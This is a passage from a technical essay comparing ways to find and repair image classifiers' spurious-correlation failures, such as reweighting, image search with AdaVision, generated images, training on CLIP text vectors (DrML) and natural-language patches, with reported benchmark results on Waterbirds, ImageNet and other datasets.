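Finding many slices creates a new problem, because someone has to decide which to correct. CB-SLICE ranks them automatically. For a slice with effective size N, the ranking score is

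$$\mathrm{SI}=\big(1-e^{-N/\tau}\big)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MC}+\frac{1+\mathrm{SC}}{2}\right)$$

MC measures how consistently the classifier gives the same wrong answer within the slice, SC measures how similar the images' concept scores are, and τ sets the penalty for small slices (it isn't a similarity threshold here). If MC is 1, SC is 0.8 and τ is 20, a slice of 60 images scores 0.90 and a slice of 5 scores 0.21.

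This is a sensible way to rank random errors lower. It helps less when there are only two classes, because every misclassified waterbird gets the same wrong answer, "landbird", so MC is 1 for any slice of waterbirds. More importantly, a consistent failure isn't necessarily a harmful one, and the formula doesn't include what happens to someone when the classifier is wrong.

LADDER's results on chest X-rays show why that matters. The classifier looks for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. It recognised about 98% of the cases with a tube and 31% of those without. The patients it missed were therefore mostly those not yet treated, who have the most to gain from a correct diagnosis. A radiologist would see this at once, and a current language model could probably explain it too, but the hospital would still have to decide how many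 extra errors on other patients to accept in exchange for missing fewer untreated ones.

Reweighting is also the wrong response to some failures. Bias-to-Text found the keyword "bee" among ImageNet pictures labelled "fly" and "boar" among pictures labelled "pig". Kim and colleagues checked the pictures and found that the labels were wrong. A fully automatic pipeline would give such pictures more weight and so teach the classifier to repeat the mistakes. Someone who looks at a few of the pictures can correct the labels instead.

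### Programs that propose and people who select

Most developers of automated pipelines don't recommend using them alone. Kim and colleagues write that Bias-to-Text should assist people rather than fully automate the search, and that users should make the final judgement. LADDER keeps people out of the search to avoid adding human bias, but experts such as clinicians check the hypotheses before any retraining.

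Clarify's ImageNet study, with its automated shortlist and suggested keywords, is the most complete example of a mixed design. Lee and colleagues expect closer integration of the two approaches to be fruitful. The study doesn't show how much the suggestions helped, because they don't report how many of the 31 phrases came from those suggestions.

Selecting keywords also takes time. With ten keywords for each of the 100 shortlisted classes, a person would have 1,000 to judge. At ten seconds each, that would take 2.8 hours, compared with about 4.5 hours for writing phrases without suggestions. The saving is modest unless the program first removes keywords that fail on new images, which would leave the person with fewer keywords to judge and better evidence for each.

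A list of suggestions can also narrow what people look for. An annotator who sees "goat" and "sheep" suggested for bighorns may overlook the "rocky hillside" behind them. Lee and colleagues chose that phrase, but it isn't among Bias-to-Text's ten keywords for the class. A tool could avoid narrowing the search by asking for the annotator's own phrase before showing the suggestions. It could then score both the same way and show sample images that match each phrase, including ones the classifier got right.

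## What else can be done with the same description?

Clarify uses a failure description only to reweight existing training images. A developer could also use the description to search for new images, generate them, or write training sentences that stand in for images. Combined with an instruction, it can become a rule that a model applies when making predictions. The abstract of Lee and colleagues' first preprint mentions one of these uses, gathering additional targeted data, but their experiments don't test it.

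### Searching for new images

AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues built for finding failures, also collects images for repairing them. Suppose someone is testing a classifier on bananas and types "banana on kitchen countertop":

1. CLIP finds the closest images in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion images with text.
2. The classifier labels these images, and the user marks some of its answers as right or wrong and rejects images that don't fit the phrase.
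3. The next search combines the phrase with images already marked, favouring those the classifier got wrong.
4. When the user wants a new idea, the language model GPT-3 suggests other phrases.

For the third step, the software averages the vectors of up to three marked images, with random weights, to get $q_i$. It then combines $q_i$ with the phrase's vector $q_t$:

$$q=\frac{\sin(w\varphi)\,q_t+\sin(\varphi-w\varphi)\,q_i}{\sin\varphi}$$

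Here φ is the angle between the two vectors and w is a random number between 0 and 1. The search stays close to the phrase when w is near 1 and moves toward images like the earlier failures when w is near 0.

Each of the 40 participants in the user study used the full tool for one round and a version that searched only by phrase for another. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Using it, 28 participants found at least one description that produced 8 to 10 failures, compared with 16 using the simpler version. A developer who already has a good phrase may gain less from the adaptive search, which is partly meant to refine vague phrases.

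Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's descriptions with those from Domino, the automated method that names clusters of errors. They took five descriptions per method for each of six ImageNet classes and tested classifiers on new images that matched them. A large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, failed on 28.5% of the images matching AdaVision's descriptions and 7.3% to 8.6% of those matching descriptions from two versions of Domino. ResNet-50 failed on 56.9% and 20.4% to 25.5%, respectively. Gao and colleagues report this as two to three times as many failures with AdaVision's descriptions.

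AdaVision had an advantage here because its users searched the same collection that supplied the test images, while Domino used only ImageNet's validation images. A strong classifier gets few of those wrong, so Domino had few errors to work from. But that shortage of errors is also a good reason to search outside the validation set.

To repair the failures, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 20 images for each of the 30 descriptions, or 600 in total. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images found with generic phrases such as "an image of a banana". The table shows accuracy in per cent.

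| Test images | Before | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New LAION-5B images matching the descriptions | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Google images matching the descriptions | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Similar scenes from other classes | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The same six classes in five other test sets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Generic images account for 9.9 points of the 18.6-point rise from 72.6% to 91.2%. The descriptions therefore contributed about 8.7 points here, but only 1.9 points on the other test sets.

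The third row shows whether the repair created new shortcuts. After training on witches riding brooms, for example, a classifier might start calling every witch's cauldron a broom. Accuracy didn't fall on such scenes or on ImageNet.

Clarify's reweighting raised accuracy on its ImageNet minority splits by 7.6 points, but this gain isn't comparable to the one Gao and colleagues found. They used a different classifier and accepted any object in the picture as a correct answer, which avoids much of the trouble with ambiguous labels. They also measured the improvement on images that nobody had used to find the failures, so their evidence that the repair worked is stronger.

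Checking 600 extra images would take a user 28 minutes at the rate people label handwritten digits, plus the time spent on images they reject. LAION-5B also covers everyday scenes much better than medical scans or satellite pictures, and CLIP's searches get worse as phrases become more complex. For object detectors, someone would also have to draw the correct boxes before training.

### Generating images from a description

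If no collection has enough suitable pictures, an image generator may be able to make them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* does this for vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. It started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a shortcut and proposed the misleading feature for each. People accepted 194 of these, correcting the feature where necessary.

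For each accepted error, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, only one of which included the misleading feature. If an umbrella had led the model to answer "rainy", both scenes would be sunny but only one would have an umbrella. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description, and people checked them. The researchers kept the 124 shortcuts for which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

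Generating images with and without the described feature tests whether that feature causes the errors, which Clarify's Error Score can't do. A Clarify user who suspected that forest backgrounds caused errors could generate the same kinds of ducks in forests and on lakes, then compare the classifier's predictions. The comparison would be valid only if the generator changed nothing but the background.

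Fine-tuning on these images also helped with shortcuts that weren't in the training set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, answered 35.2% of the questions about held-out shortcuts correctly. Training on the original pictures for other shortcuts raised this to 45.6%, and training on the generated pictures instead raised it to 78.4%. The generated set was ten times as large, though, which may explain part of the difference, and the test covered only about 25 shortcuts. Performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, a drop that Gao and colleagues didn't see on ImageNet.

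Other generation methods don't need a written description. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, learn a text token for the part of the picture that defines the class. A diffusion model then combines that part with elements from other classes, and the classifier trains on the results. A phrase such as "forest" could specify which elements to add, which would be useful when there are many to choose from.

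Generated pictures can contain errors that matter for training. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) shows a generated bird with lobster claws for a head. In another case, a prompt for a red square produced a picture of Red Square in Moscow. Newer generators probably make fewer such mistakes than the 2022 model used there, but someone still has to check that each picture fits its label.

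### Training on sentences instead of images

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DrML, lets a developer train a classifier on sentences about the images it gets wrong, without generating pictures. It works with classifiers like Clarify's, which are small and take image vectors from CLIP as input. CLIP's text vectors have the same length, so the classifier can also be trained on the vector for "a photo of a pelican in the bamboo forest", with the label "waterbird".

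It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors form two separate clusters. The distance between them is called the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap is roughly the same for every image and its caption. If x is the image vector, y the caption vector and g the gap, then x = y + g, and a linear classifier with weights W gives

$$Wx = Wy + Wg$$

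The image and the caption get the same scores if Wg = 0. Training tends to produce such weights because every image has the same component along g. That component can't help distinguish classes, so a penalty on large weights pushes the weights in that direction to zero. Zhang and colleagues proved this for squared loss with such a penalty, assuming that the gap is constant and at right angles to the differences between images, and that the image vectors average zero apart from the gap.

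Suppose a picture has the vector (2, −1, 1) and its caption has (2, −1, 0), so the gap is (0, 0, 1). With weights of (1, 0.5, 0), both score 1.5. If the third weight were 0.4, the picture would score 1.9 and the caption would still score 1.5.

In practice, the gap varies a little. Subtracting the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text removes most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues gave captions instead of photographs to a classifier that detects 80 kinds of objects. Its decisions on captions and photographs agreed 96.4% of the time, or 98.4% after the subtraction, but a classifier with random weights reached 86.4%. The F1 score, averaged over the objects, was 67.9% for photographs and 54.3% for captions, rising to 61.7% for captions after the subtraction. Sentences can therefore substitute for images, but the classifier performs less well on them.

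For Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues combined 200 bird species with four backgrounds to make 800 basic sentences, then varied the wording with 80 templates. They used the sentences about the two rare groups to further train a classifier already trained on images. They also trained another classifier on sentences alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Group | Original classifier | Images, then sentences | Sentences only | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
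|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| Landbird on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Landbird on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms Just Train Twice and performs similarly to Group DRO. For waterbirds on land, however, Just Train Twice does slightly better than their method, and Group DRO does 18 points better. Just Train Twice's lead is negligible, since the percentages imply that it got four more of the 133 images right. Group DRO's lead suggests that reweighting real images works better than their method when the dataset contains some images from the group in question and the images' groups are known.

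Training on sentences barely changes accuracy on the common pictures. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell by less than a point, compared with more than five points for Group DRO. This method might therefore suit a developer who can't accept the loss of average accuracy that Clarify's participants caused on Waterbirds.

DrML requires a classifier built on CLIP. In *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement with an adapter, a small network that translates CLIP's vectors into another classifier's features. They trained the adapter on images by comparing its output with the classifier's own features. It could then translate text vectors too, so they could retrain the classifier's last layer on sentences.

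With an ordinary ResNet-18, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 73.7% on Waterbirds and from 35.6% to 81.6% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by 6.8 points on Waterbirds but fell by 10.3 on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on validation images did better, reaching worst-group accuracies of 81.3% and 85.5%. The repair still needed some labelled images, because Jiang and colleagues used group labels to select the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy.

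Sentences did better than validation images on NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and vehicles in different surroundings. Accuracy on images with unusual surroundings rose from 75.1% to 77.7% with sentences and fell to 73.7% with validation images.

### Rules that apply at prediction time

All these methods retrain the classifier for each new correction, which isn't necessary with the natural-language patches that Murty and colleagues developed for text classifiers. Each patch has the form "if c, then q", such as "if food is described as bomb, then food is good". The model has to determine whether c holds for the input text and what q implies for the answer.

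Two added components do this. A gate estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds for text x, and an interpreter I(x, q) predicts the label from the text and the consequence. The patched model combines the interpreter's prediction with the original prediction f(x):

$$\mathrm{Fix}(x)=g(x,c)\,I(x,q)+\big[1-g(x,c)\big]f(x)$$

In an invented example, the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.3 probability of being positive. If the gate outputs 0.9 and the interpreter 0.95, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.89. For a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant, the gate might output 0.05. With the other two values unchanged, the probability would rise only from 0.3 to 0.33. If there are several patches, the model uses only the one whose condition is most likely to hold.

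Murty and colleagues trained both components once, on examples made from templates. The examples include invented words, such as "wug", that mean something good in one example and something bad in another, so the interpreter can't memorise their meanings and has to use the patch. Users can then add, edit or remove patches without retraining, as long as the patches resemble the templates.

The improvements on real reviews were small but consistent. Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 93.2% for reviews containing slang such as "bomb", and from 93.1% to 94.5% for those mentioning stars. On a task of identifying married couples in text, seven patches raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the results for stars or married couples. Sixteen were enough for slang, but fine-tuning on them made the model worse at handling the same words in their ordinary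 sense.

The gate is the main weakness. On the marriage task, six of the seven patches made the model worse when used alone, because the gate applied them to the wrong sentences. Using all seven together improved the model, because the gate was better at ranking the conditions than at deciding whether any single one applied. Clarify's similarity threshold has a related problem, because it depends on absolute scores rather than on comparisons between phrases.

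A failure description can't serve as a patch by itself, because it supplies only the condition. The patch "If the background is a forest, then the bird is a waterbird" would correct the ducks but misclassify the owls. The annotator would have to add what the model should look at instead, such as the bird's feet or bill, and Clarify was designed so that people wouldn't have to do this. In addition, Murty and colleagues tested patches only on text.

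Earlier research used written explanations to produce training labels. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), Hancock and colleagues asked people to explain their labels. A program converted each explanation into a labelling rule, such as labelling two people as married if "his wife" appears between their names. The rules labelled many new texts, with some mistakes, and a classifier learned from the results. Clarify's combination of class, phrase and threshold is also a rule made from words, but it predicts where the classifier will be wrong instead of supplying the right label.

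Large models can also follow a written correction in the prompt. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* told models that a picture might contain misleading features and asked them to describe those features, then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Guessing would give 40.7%, so the instruction was far from a full solution. On ordinary questions, accuracy rose or fell by only about two points.

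The instruction was the same for every picture and didn't name the misleading feature. A specific description, such as "an umbrella doesn't mean that it's raining", might help more, but the researchers didn't test one. The models are also old, and stronger ones may make better use of such instructions.

### Which method suits which failure?

Reweighting needs no new data, so it is the easiest of these methods to try when the training set has enough images of the affected kind. The table lists what the alternatives need besides the description, and when they are likely to be better.

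| Method | What else it needs | When it is likely to beat reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for images | A large collection that covers the situation, and someone to check the results | The training set has few or no such images |
| Generating images | A generator that can draw the situation, and someone to check the results | Suitable photographs are hard to find, or the cause is uncertain |
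| Training on sentences | A classifier built on CLIP or connected to it, and sentences that name the right class | There are no suitable images, or accuracy on common pictures must not fall |
| Patches | A consequence for each condition, and a model trained to use patches | A text classifier needs a correction that is easy to undo |
| Instructions in a prompt | A model that can follow them | The developer can't retrain the model |

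These recommendations combine results from different models and datasets, so they are only a rough guide. None of these studies compared all the methods on the same classifier.

### A class with no minority images

The case against reweighting is clearest when a class has no minority images. Zhang and colleagues created this situation with dSpritesV, a dataset of coloured shapes. The classifier had to distinguish triangles from squares, but every training triangle was orange and every training square was green. It learned to tell them apart by colour, and was 6.2% accurate on green triangles and 3.4% accurate on orange squares.

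An annotator looking at misclassified triangles would type "green", which is correct but useless for reweighting, because no triangle in the training set is green. No other weighting would help either, since a classifier that uses only colour classifies every training image correctly.

The sentence "a small green triangle", with the label "triangle", is a training example that a colour-based classifier gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method can therefore repair failures that Group DRO and Just Train Twice can't. The argument is sound, but they don't report the classifier's accuracy on dSpritesV after such a repair. Using sentences to estimate accuracy was also unreliable for some shapes. The estimate for pink triangles was 50%, but the classifier got 98.6% of the pictures right.

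Waterbirds provides better evidence. The classifier trained only on sentences recognised 56.4% of waterbirds on land, while the original classifier recognised 32.3%, even though it had trained on the dataset's images, including its few waterbirds on land. CLIP had already learned what pelicans and forests look like, and the classifier learned from the sentences that a pelican in a forest is still a waterbird.
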